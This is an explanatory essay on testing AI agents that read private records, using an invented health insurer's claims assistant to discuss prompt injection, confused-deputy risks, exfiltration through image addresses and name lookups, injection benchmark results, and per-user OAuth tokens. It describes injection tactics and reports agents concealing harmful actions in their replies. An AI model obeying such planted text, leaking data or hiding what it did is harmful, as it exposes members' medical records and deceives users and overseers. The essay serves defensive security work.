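# Testing AI agents that read private records: prompt injection, least privilege, and the chat and API surfaces

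## An agent that looks up records for its users, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model, a program that reads and writes text, run in a loop so that it can use other software before it answers. A plain chatbot replies from what it learned in training, but an agent can request data from another system, read the result, and then either reply or make another request. This suits customer service, where most questions can be answered from a record, such as an account balance, a delivery date, or the price of a doctor's visit. It also gives a program that follows written instructions access to private records, and some of the text the program reads comes from people the company has no reason to trust. Security testers therefore attack such agents, with the owner's permission, to find out whose records they can extract and how.

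The example throughout is an invented agent, a health insurer's claims assistant open to 2,000,000 members. It has three tools, which are operations that the model can request and ordinary software carries out. The get_member tool returns a member's details, list_claims returns the bills that clinics have sent the insurer for that member, and search_notes searches the notes that clinics attach to those bills. The tools can read records but not change them.

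### One question, from the page to the record and back

Member 1041 signs in to the insurer's website, opens the assistant and types "what did my last visit cost?" The page where she types and reads the answer is the chat surface. It sends her message to the agent API, an address that other software can also call to run the agent. The harness is the ordinary software behind the API that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns its answer.

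The harness begins the model's input with the system prompt, in which the operator, here the insurer, explains what the assistant is for, limits it to the signed-in member's claims, and gives her member number. Descriptions of the three tools follow, then any earlier messages, then the new question. Before answering, the model writes a tool call, a structured text request equivalent to "list the claims of member 1041". The model has no connection to any database, so the harness recognizes the tool call by its format and sends a matching request to the data API, the service that holds the records. The data API contains no language model. It checks the key that came with the request, finds the claims, and returns them as structured text.

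Suppose the most recent date shows two claims, one for $180 and one for $45. The harness adds them to the input and runs the model again. The amounts alone don't show which claim was for the visit, so the model calls search_notes, which returns the clinic's note mentioning an examination and a blood test. On the third run, the model answers that the visit cost $180 and the blood test cost $45. By then its input contains text from the insurer, the member, the claims database and whoever typed the note at the clinic.

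*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, divides the same job into four steps. The model classifies the question and then turns it into a database query, the database runs the query, and the model summarizes the result. Park's test agent wrote its own queries, whereas the insurer's agent picks one of three tools and fills in the parameters. That gives an attacker much less to manipulate, but the member number is one of the parameters, so an attacker could still try to make the agent look up someone else's records.

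### One stream of text

The model receives the insurer's instructions, the member's question and the clinic's note as one continuous stream of tokens, the short pieces of text on which a language model works (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Role tags divide the stream by marking each stretch as system text, user text, tool output or the model's own earlier writing. The tags are a convention that each model learns in training, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that different model families mark the same role with entirely different sequences. Tool results are divided further, because agents usually receive data in a format such as JSON, which separates items with curly braces and similar delimiters (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026).

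Developers intend the labels to determine which instructions take priority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes the usual order, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in third-party content. Under this order, the agent may use facts from a clinic's note in its answer, but the note cannot on its own authorize the agent to do something else.

Nothing enforces that order the way an operating system enforces file permissions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command.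 A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training and clearer marking of outside text can make the model more likely to respect the labels, but neither guarantees that it will.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how weak the labels are. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to each piece of text. Style affected the assigned role more than the label did, so text that read like a user's request registered as one even inside a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the least role confusion and 70% of those with the most. The method needs access to a model's internals, so testers cannot apply it directly to the closed commercial models that an insurer might well rent.

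### Who can write into the stream

A tester first has to work out who can get text into the model's input, and through which surface. The example agent has three surfaces: the chat surface, the agent API and the data API. The tester has to consider four kinds of people.

| Who | Chat surface | Agent API | Records behind the data API |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed-in member | Types messages | Can send requests from her own script, with the key her browser already holds | Edits her own contact details on the insurer's website; get_member returns them |
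| Another member | Nothing in her conversation | Nothing in her conversation | Edits his own details, which reach her conversation only if a tool call returns the wrong record |
| A clinic | Nothing | Nothing | Writes notes; search_notes returns them |
| An outsider with no account | Nothing, unless a member pastes in the outsider's text | Requests without a valid key, which the API should refuse | Nothing directly, but a clinic may copy the outsider's letter into a note |

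Two of these entries are easy to overlook. The chat page may cap the length of a message or offer only a text box, but the page itself enforces those limits, so a member can open her browser's developer tools, see the request that the page sends, and write a different one. The clinic's staff have never seen the assistant, but what they write enters the model's input whenever a member asks a question that retrieves it.

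It also matters whether anyone outside the insurer can reach the data API. If the API responds to requests from the internet, an attacker can bypass the model and request records directly. The only remaining protection is then object-level authorization, which checks on every request that the caller is allowed to see that particular record.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat text from someone without authority as an instruction. In the direct form, the person using the agent types the instructions to try to make it break its operator's rules. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in content that the agent will read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) includes retrieved records and tool responses in that content, and the insurer's agent reads no other content of this kind.

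In one example of direct prompt injection, the system prompt restricts the assistant to insurance claims. A member types that this rule has lapsed and asks for a limerick about dentists, and the assistant writes one. This harms no one, but the rule that limits the assistant to her own claims is in the same prompt and has the same force as the rule that failed.

As a harmless example of indirect injection, suppose a clinic's note ends with an instruction for any program that reads it to finish with the words "have a sunny day". Member 1041 asks what her visit cost, and the agent gives the right amount and adds the phrase. Neither she nor the insurer asked for it, and she cannot tell where it came from. David C describes a less innocent case, in which a job applicant's CV contains hidden text instructing the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

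In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. Researchers had at first assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompts. Greshake and colleagues observed that an application that retrieves text blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker needs access only to something the application will retrieve, not to the application itself. In an agent, injected text can influence not only the wording of the answer but also which tool the model calls, the arguments it passes and how it interprets the results.

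The terms for these attacks are not settled. *LLM01*, an early entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks, treated direct injection and "jailbreaking" as the same thing. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, objects to this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he says jailbreaking means tricking a model into embarrassing its vendor, while prompt injection comes from mixing trusted and untrusted text. He argues that developers who confuse the two conclude that the problem is somebody else's. The distinction matters in practice because an insurer may not much mind a rude limerick, but will mind a great deal if the same technique opens a stranger's file.

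The usual definition may also be too narrow. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that some attacks contain no recognizable instruction and work by changing the context. The paper tested detectors on 8,400 emails that came in two versions, alike except for one clause, which in one version asserted some authority. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, scored 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, a sentence in a clinic's note saying that the patient's daughter now manages her account gives no order and might be true, but it could still affect whose claims the agent lists next.

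It is hard to say how often prompt injection happens in practice. It came first in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so that few clear cases become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways in.

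### Whose authority the agent uses

Most security engineers would apply the principle of least privilege here, which says that every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was to limit damage, because a program that goes wrong can misuse only the access it has. They illustrate the general problem with an airline. A reservation agent may change bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might well keep that list from the reservation agent, even though he could look up any one passenger on it.

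The insurer's assistant has the same problem as the reservation agent, but to a greater degree. To answer member 1041, it needs only that member's records. If the harness gives it a shared service credential, a single key that can read every user's records no matter who is asking, it also has access to 1,999,999 other people's records in every conversation. Whether it reads only the right records then depends on the model entering the correct member number.

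Norm Hardy, a systems architect, named this failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, permission to write in its own system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users choose a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

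The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on his behalf. Hardy concluded that the program "serves two masters" and has no way to keep the authority it gets from each separate. He also points out that the code for writing the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated reason.

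The insurer's agent also acts with authority from two sources. The member lends it her right to see record 1041, and the insurer lends it a key. If she asks for member 1042's claims and the model writes that tool call, the data API accepts the key and returns that member's claims, with every component working as designed. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. Under that scheme, the compiler can write to the output file only if the user gives it a ticket for that file. A user-scoped credential, a short-lived key that lets the agent read only what the signed-in user may read, applies much the same idea.

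David C thinks the comparison holds with one difference. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer can only make attacks less likely and reduce their effects. To estimate the worst case, David C proposes assuming that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. For the insurer with a shared service credential, the attacker could then read the claims history of two million people.

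### Three conditions for data theft

Willison offers a test that an agent's owner can apply without running the agent. An agent exposes its user to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison writes that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data.

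The example agent meets the first condition because get_member and list_claims exist to fetch private data. It meets the second through search_notes. It also meets the third, even though it cannot send email or post to a website. This is a reason to define the exfiltration channel broadly, as any route by which data the agent has read can reach an attacker.

Willison had in mind an honest user whose assistant follows instructions in a stranger's text. An insurer also has to guard against dishonest members. In that case the member's own message is the untrusted content, and if it persuades the agent to show her a neighbor's claims, the answer itself leaks the data, without any other channel.

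### What "read-only" rules out

Owners of such agents are partly right to be reassured that the tools cannot change anything. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use, and read-only tools address the second. Text in a clinic's note cannot make the example agent delete a claim or alter a payment. But the unauthorized release of medical bills is itself harmful, and the insurer cannot undo it by restoring a backup.

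An agent can also leak data without having a tool for sending it. Many chat pages turn certain notation in the model's output into images. To show an image, the member's browser automatically requests it from the address in the text, and the server at that address can log any extra characters added to the end. If a note steers the model into ending its answer with an image whose address includes the member's diagnosis, her browser sends the diagnosis to the attacker's server, and she sees only a blank square. A link can leak data the same way, but she has to click it. OWASP's early entry described this type of attack, and Willison reports that vendors have usually responded to real cases by blocking the path the data takes out.

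The attack can work even if the picture never loads. Before a computer contacts a server by name, it has to ask the internet's naming system for the server's numerical address, and the domain's owner can run the machine that answers. An attacker who owns the domain and gets a few words into the first part of the name can read them in that machine's log. A firewall that blocks the connection may still let the lookup through.

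Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release it. Read-only access lets an agent see the data but does not stop it from releasing that data.

Sometimes a "read-only" tool can still change data. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* shows this with a widely downloaded database connector for agents, whose read-only limit was in the connector's own code. In a simulated help desk, a customer's support ticket could lead the agent to write secret login tokens where the customer could see them. Docker, which hosted the package, removed it after TrendAI's report in January 2026. For the insurer, it matters whether the data API itself refuses changes or only the tool in front of it does.

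### Where to put the protection

People who build and test these agents agree on most of the above but disagree about where the main defense belongs. Some would put it in the model, by training it to rank the operator's instructions over the user's and the user's over a clinic's, then attacking it to see whether the ranking holds. Others would put it in the permissions. They assume, as OWASP's 2026 list advises, that someone will get past the model's instructions, and they limit what the agent can reach when that happens. A third group would put it in the ordinary software around the model, which consists of the two APIs and the harness. They think testers should examine this software directly, as they would any web service, because an attacker doesn't have to use the chat page.

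An owner with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each, and the decision depends on three factual questions. Does a model that resists common injections also resist an attacker who revises each attempt after studying the model's replies? If the agent's credentials give access only to the signed-in member's records, is there still something worth stealing? If a tester attacks the agent through the chat window and finds nothing, does that result also hold for the API?

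## The case for training the model to resist injected instructions

The insurer rents the language model inside its claims assistant from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and many other businesses whose agents read email, contracts or support tickets do the same. People who want the main defense in the model argue that if the company training it can get it to ignore planted instructions reliably, every application that runs on it becomes safer at once, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection.

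Attackers gain from scale in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward the reader's internal messages. The attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. A clinic's billing software could likewise add a footer containing an injected instruction to every note it sends the insurer, and a model that ignores the footer protects all the affected members before anyone at the insurer notices it.

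Planted text can also do harm without exceeding any permission. Suppose a note leads the agent to tell member 1041 that the insurer refused a claim it had actually paid. The agent read only her records, which its key allowed, so a stricter key would not have helped. Here the defense depends on the model treating the note only as information about a visit.

### How a model learns whose instructions count

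The harness labels each message it sends to the rented model with a role, and software at the model company turns the roles into the markers that divide the stream. Two things can go wrong before the model's training matters. If a programmer at the insurer pastes clinics' notes into the system message, those notes get the same rank as the insurer's instructions. And if the software doesn't change imitation markers in a note, the note's writer can use them to end the tool result early and begin what looks like a message from the user.

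The markers have little effect until the model is trained to act on them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 method by Wallace and colleagues among the recipes for doing this. In methods of this sort, the developer writes a conversation in which the system message sets a rule, the user asks for something, and a tool result contains an instruction that nobody with authority gave. The developer then works out how the model would have answered without the planted instruction, and trains it to give the same answer with the instruction present. For the clinic's note that asks every program to say "have a sunny day", the target answer states only the cost of the visit.

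A model trained only on examples of ignoring lower-ranked instructions would learn to disregard its users as well, so the developer adds conversations in which the lower-ranked request doesn't conflict with the higher-ranked rule. For example, if the insurer's instructions don't specify a language and the member asks for an answer in Spanish, the model should reply in Spanish.

Teaching the model to handle tool results is harder, since facts and instructions can look alike. A clinic might write "count the blood test with the March visit, not the April one". Grammatically that is an instruction, and the agent needs it to tell the member what her March visit cost. The model has to learn to use such sentences for the task it already has, without taking new tasks from them.

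Developers can go further with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on simulated tasks. An attacker, often another model, plants instructions in the simulated emails and records. The model earns a reward when it finishes the user's task without following the planted instructions. Since the reward depends on what the model does, training can cover attacks that no one wrote out as examples.

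This training gives the model a strong tendency to resist injected instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. Training has to work against the influence of style that Ye and colleagues measured. The only way to find out how well it has worked is to attack the trained model many times and count how many attacks succeed.

### Checks on what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic puts prompt injection among its highest priorities for agents, and in many of its products it supplements training with probes. These inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. The term "probe" usually means a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, similar to the ones Ye and colleagues built. In the example agent, a probe would examine what search_notes returned before the model wrote its next tool call.

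A separate classifier checks the model's tool calls before they run and blocks any that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination of the two layers auto mode, and argues that an attack would have to defeat each one independently.

The company tested this on agents that operate a web browser. It built 110 environments, wrote attacks that worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and made ten attempts in each environment. With the checks off, Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction in 29 attempts (2.64%), across ten environments. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded. Attacks on its predecessor, Fable 5, succeeded in 6.04% of attempts with the checks off and only once with auto mode on.

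Earlier tests show the same pattern, though they used other attacks and their rates do not form a trend. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with the model alone, and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that the checks cut the rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%. In all these tests, the checks removed most of the risk that training had left, which supports using them rather than relying on training alone.

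Most of the 29 successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were against older models. Anthropic also runs filters for dangerous hacking and biology requests, and when one triggers, an older model may answer in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts account for 21 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts where an older model answered and under 1% of those where Fable 5.1 did. An insurer that picks a model for its resistance to injection should therefore find out which model answers when a filter triggers.

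The insurer has two more reasons to be careful with the figures for auto mode. Auto mode belongs to Anthropic's own products, so a company that writes its own harness cannot assume that the same checks run on its traffic. A classifier that looks only at tool calls also cannot catch a leak in the answer, as with the image address that carries a member's diagnosis to a stranger's server.

The two layers are also not quite as independent as they sound, because the same attack can get past both. A note saying that the patient's daughter now manages her account contains no instruction for a probe to flag. If the model then requests the daughter's claims, the classifier receives an ordinary request to list claims.

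### The 2026 competition

The best public evidence on how well models resist planted instructions comes from a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 8,648 of which succeeded.

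Eighteen scenarios gave the agent tools for work such as online retail, healthcare and finance. Fifteen involved programming, and in eight the agent used a graphical interface through screenshots and a mouse. Each scenario specified an honest user's task, one place where the attacker's text would appear, and a harmful action the attacker wanted. In one, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

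Participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. The agent then had one turn to respond. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The attack success rate, meaning the share of all attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

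An attempt usually counted as successful only if it passed two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. The headline rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about half of those. The more robust models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts. For an insurer, the relevant figure is the rate of harmful actions, because a member's diagnosis has been disclosed whether or not the agent mentions it.

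Some of the results support the case for training. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general ability. If so, developers can work on resistance through training, and buyers cannot infer it from how capable a model seems.

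The experiments on reusing attacks support the other side. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of near-identical texts, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The participants' most successful tactic was imitating the model's own private reasoning, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about style.

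Dziemian and colleagues take this to mean that the weakness lies in how developers generally train models to follow instructions, and they call for defenses in the surrounding system as well. Training a model to resist injected instructions could make every application that uses it safer at once, but those applications would also share its remaining weaknesses, and an attacker who finds one can use it on all of them.

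Newer models have since superseded all 13, so the rates serve mainly as a baseline.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan turned the attacks from its contests into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that it runs on new models. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. Contest participants tailor their attacks to the models they target, and those models then do worse, so Anthropic makes the comparison fairer by reporting results only for models that the contests had not targeted. The benchmark therefore measures how well attacks on other models carry over to this one, whereas someone after the insurer's records would develop attacks against the insurer's own agent.

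The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts at a scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, this probability would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Fable 5.1, Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs, so p is about 0.07%, and the formula gives about 1.0% for fifteen attempts, which is the figure in the card.

The formula does not always fit so well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, where strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing a hundred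 times in others.

These are the September results for Anthropic's models, without its probes or any other protection specific to injection:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The gap is wide, although the comparison is not perfectly even. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

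Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a graphical interface, where the failure rate within fifteen attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% in programming tasks and 0.0% in tool use, the setting closest to the claims assistant. In the contest, tool use had been the weakest of the three settings overall, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding. The new result is encouraging for the insurer, whose agent has three tools and doesn't operate a graphical interface. It was measured on the model without probes, so it should apply reasonably well to a company that writes its own harness.

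A rate of 0.1% is an average over attacks, nearly all of which fail on nearly everyone, so it does not mean that one member in a thousand is at risk. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, they worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. A clinic's note that works once will probably work on a good share of the members whose questions retrieve it.

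Scores also apply only to one version of the test. In August, The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts, on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the September runs also let older models answer when a filter triggered. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the rates it reports against attackers who adapt are far higher in some settings.

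### Models released since September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 followed in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, again mostly in graphical interfaces. An insurer that wants a cheap, fast model for simple questions about claims therefore gives up less resistance to injection than it might fear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November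 9, so the 0.0% result for tool use is already for an older model.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol" but gives no rate. The Space Lab found a 20.0% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within fifteen attempts on the smaller version of the benchmark, so a significant improvement could still leave many attacks succeeding. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and scored them on a scale where higher is better.

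Customers cannot compare such figures directly. To choose between two suppliers based on resistance to injection, the insurer will have to run the same attacks on both.

It is unclear whether the rates can reach zero and stay there. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* set Anthropic's results beside OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, since a model can resist every attack in a given set and still have a weakness that nobody has found.

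### What the benchmark leaves out for a claims assistant

Every scenario in the contest had an honest user and an attacker who controlled part of one outside source. At the insurer, this corresponds to the malicious clinic. The contest did not include a case like the dishonest member.

Her case is different because the model is supposed to obey her. Training the model to rank the user above tool content protects her from the clinic's note, but it doesn't protect against her. Only the insurer's system prompt outranks what she types, so the model has to keep to the operator's rules when a user pushes against them, and tests with planted text don't measure whether it does. A model can be good at resisting planted text and still be worse at refusing users. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, yet in Anthropic's tests of programming and computer use it refused malicious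 requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Those requests were for things like malware, which is very different from asking for a neighbor's medical bills, but they also came from the user.

The attempt need not involve an injection. Member 1041 might type "what did my husband's last visit cost? He's member 1042". She has not told the agent to ignore anything, and her message has no hidden text or odd formatting for a probe to find. The tool call that follows is properly formed. The request is improper only if her husband hasn't authorized her to see his claims, and her message doesn't show whether he has.

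Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The model with the best score on planted instructions is therefore slightly more likely than Opus 5 to believe a member who says she has her husband's permission. But it is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, so a system prompt that forbids looking up any member number but 1041 would probably work better than one that only asks the agent to respect privacy.

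An agent can expose private records even when there is no attacker. A member who types her own number as 1014 instead of 1041 is asking for a stranger's claims in good faith, and an agent that does exactly what she asks will fetch them.

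## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

The mistyped number does no harm if the data API refuses to give member 1014's claims to member 1041, even if the agent doesn't notice the error or the member entered the number on purpose. People who favor permissions as the main defense want this rule enforced by software that doesn't interpret prose, so that no wording can get around it.

Prompt injection has no known fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection, so David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Filtering for known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword them endlessly. If the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

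OWASP calls the underlying mistake excessive agency. Its entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers any system that can take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause, including honest errors as well as attacks. The entry traces the problem to tools the job doesn't need, permissions broader than the job needs, and actions that nobody confirms. In one of its examples, which is close to the insurer's case, an extension meant to read the current user's documents connects with an account that can open everybody's. Infosecurity Magazine reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

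Human approval helps the insurer less than the other two remedies. OWASP suggests that a person approve high-impact actions, but in a claims chat the only person available is the member, and she may be the attacker.

### One key for everyone, or one key for each member

The shared service credential is the simpler design, because the insurer's programmers create it once and it works in every conversation. But it lets a single wrong tool call reach any member's records, and if the API treats a blank member number as "all members", one call can return many members' records at once.

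Suppose a dishonest member writes a script that sends messages to the agent, and one message in a thousand gets the model to reveal a stranger's claim. After 100,000 messages, she has about 100 claims. A model ten times as resistant would cut that to about 10, but she could still get about 100 by sending a million messages.

A request limit slows an attacker down. OWASP recommends such limits but classes them as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it. If the insurer allowed each account 600 tool calls a day and each call returned a different member's record, copying every record through one account would take more than nine years. But a member who wants only her neighbor's record needs one call, which the limit would allow.

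With a user-scoped credential, the same script gets her own claims or a refusal. If the data API checks the credential properly, she gets no strangers' claims, however often she fools the model. Proponents of this view care more that the protection doesn't depend on the model than about any particular attack success rate.

### From sign-in to record

To work this way, the insurer needs software that makes a new key for each member. A common method is token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines it as an extension of OAuth, the widely used framework for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf.

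When member 1041 signs in, the insurer's authorization server gives her browser an access token, a short text that identifies her and is valid only at the agent API. The token is signed so that any alteration can be detected. The chat page sends the token with each message, and the agent API checks it before running the agent.

The data API should reject that token, because the authorization server issued it for a different service, so the harness exchanges it for another. The harness sends the authorization server the member's token as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is acting for, and an "actor token", which identifies the claims assistant. It requests a token that works at the data API and allows it to read member details, claims and notes. The member's original token can list who may act for her, which lets the authorization server refuse the exchange to any other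 program.

The harness should also prove its identity with a secret. Jones and colleagues leave this optional, but they warn that without this proof anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

The token that comes back contains five things that matter here:

| Field | In the example | What the data API does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Member 1041 | Returns only records she may see |
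| Actor | The claims assistant | Logs it, and applies any stricter rules for the assistant |
| Audience | The data API | Rejects tokens issued for any other service |
| Scope | Read member details, claims and notes | Rejects every other kind of request |
| Expiry | 300 seconds after issue | Rejects the token after that |

The harness attaches this token to each request it sends to the data API. It never puts the token into the model's input, so nobody can get the model to reveal it.

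If the token identifies only the member, the data API can't distinguish the assistant's requests from hers. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. If the token also identifies the assistant, which they call delegation, the insurer can see in its logs which requests came through the assistant. The data API can also give the assistant less than it gives the member. For example, she may need to see her bank details on the website, but the assistant doesn't need them to explain a bill.

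The short lifetime matters because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the member signs out, the second token keeps working until it expires, unless the insurer builds a way to cancel it. The token in the standard's worked example lasts 60 seconds.

An insurer that runs the website, the agent and the data API can decide what each field means. Agreeing on those meanings is harder when an agent works across several companies. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across all kinds of token.

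### Where the member number comes from

All of this fails if the data API verifies the token and then looks up whatever member number the request contains. The token proves that member 1041 is signed in, but the number in the request comes from the model's tool call, which anything in the model's input can influence.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit an agent even when its sequence of tool calls is fixed. In a smart-home experiment, the researchers attacked CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model, which cannot call tools, processes outside text. The homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to that message. CaMeL made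 the planned calls in the right order and gave the attacker access.

The insurer can avoid this by removing the member number from the tools' inputs. The model's call then specifies only "claims since March", and the harness fills in 1041 from the token. A member who types 1014 by mistake still gets her own claims. The data API should still compare the member number in each request with the subject of the token, because other software may call the API and the harness may contain a bug. When a request contains a claim number or note number, the API should look up which member it belongs to and make the same comparison.

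This also handles a member who asks about her husband's visit. If the insurer records which members have authorized others to see their claims, the tool can offer a choice between "me" and "my spouse". Ordinary software can then turn the choice into a number, and the data API can check the authorization record before it answers.

### Passing tokens along

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. If the insurer used it, an MCP server would sit between the harness and the data API. The server's programmers might be tempted to have it forward the harness's token to the API, since that avoids a token exchange and the token already identifies the right member.

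Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued specifically for it and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another API. The server needs a separate token to call that API. A data API that accepted forwarded tokens would have to accept tokens meant for other services, so a thief could use a token stolen from any of those services to read medical bills.

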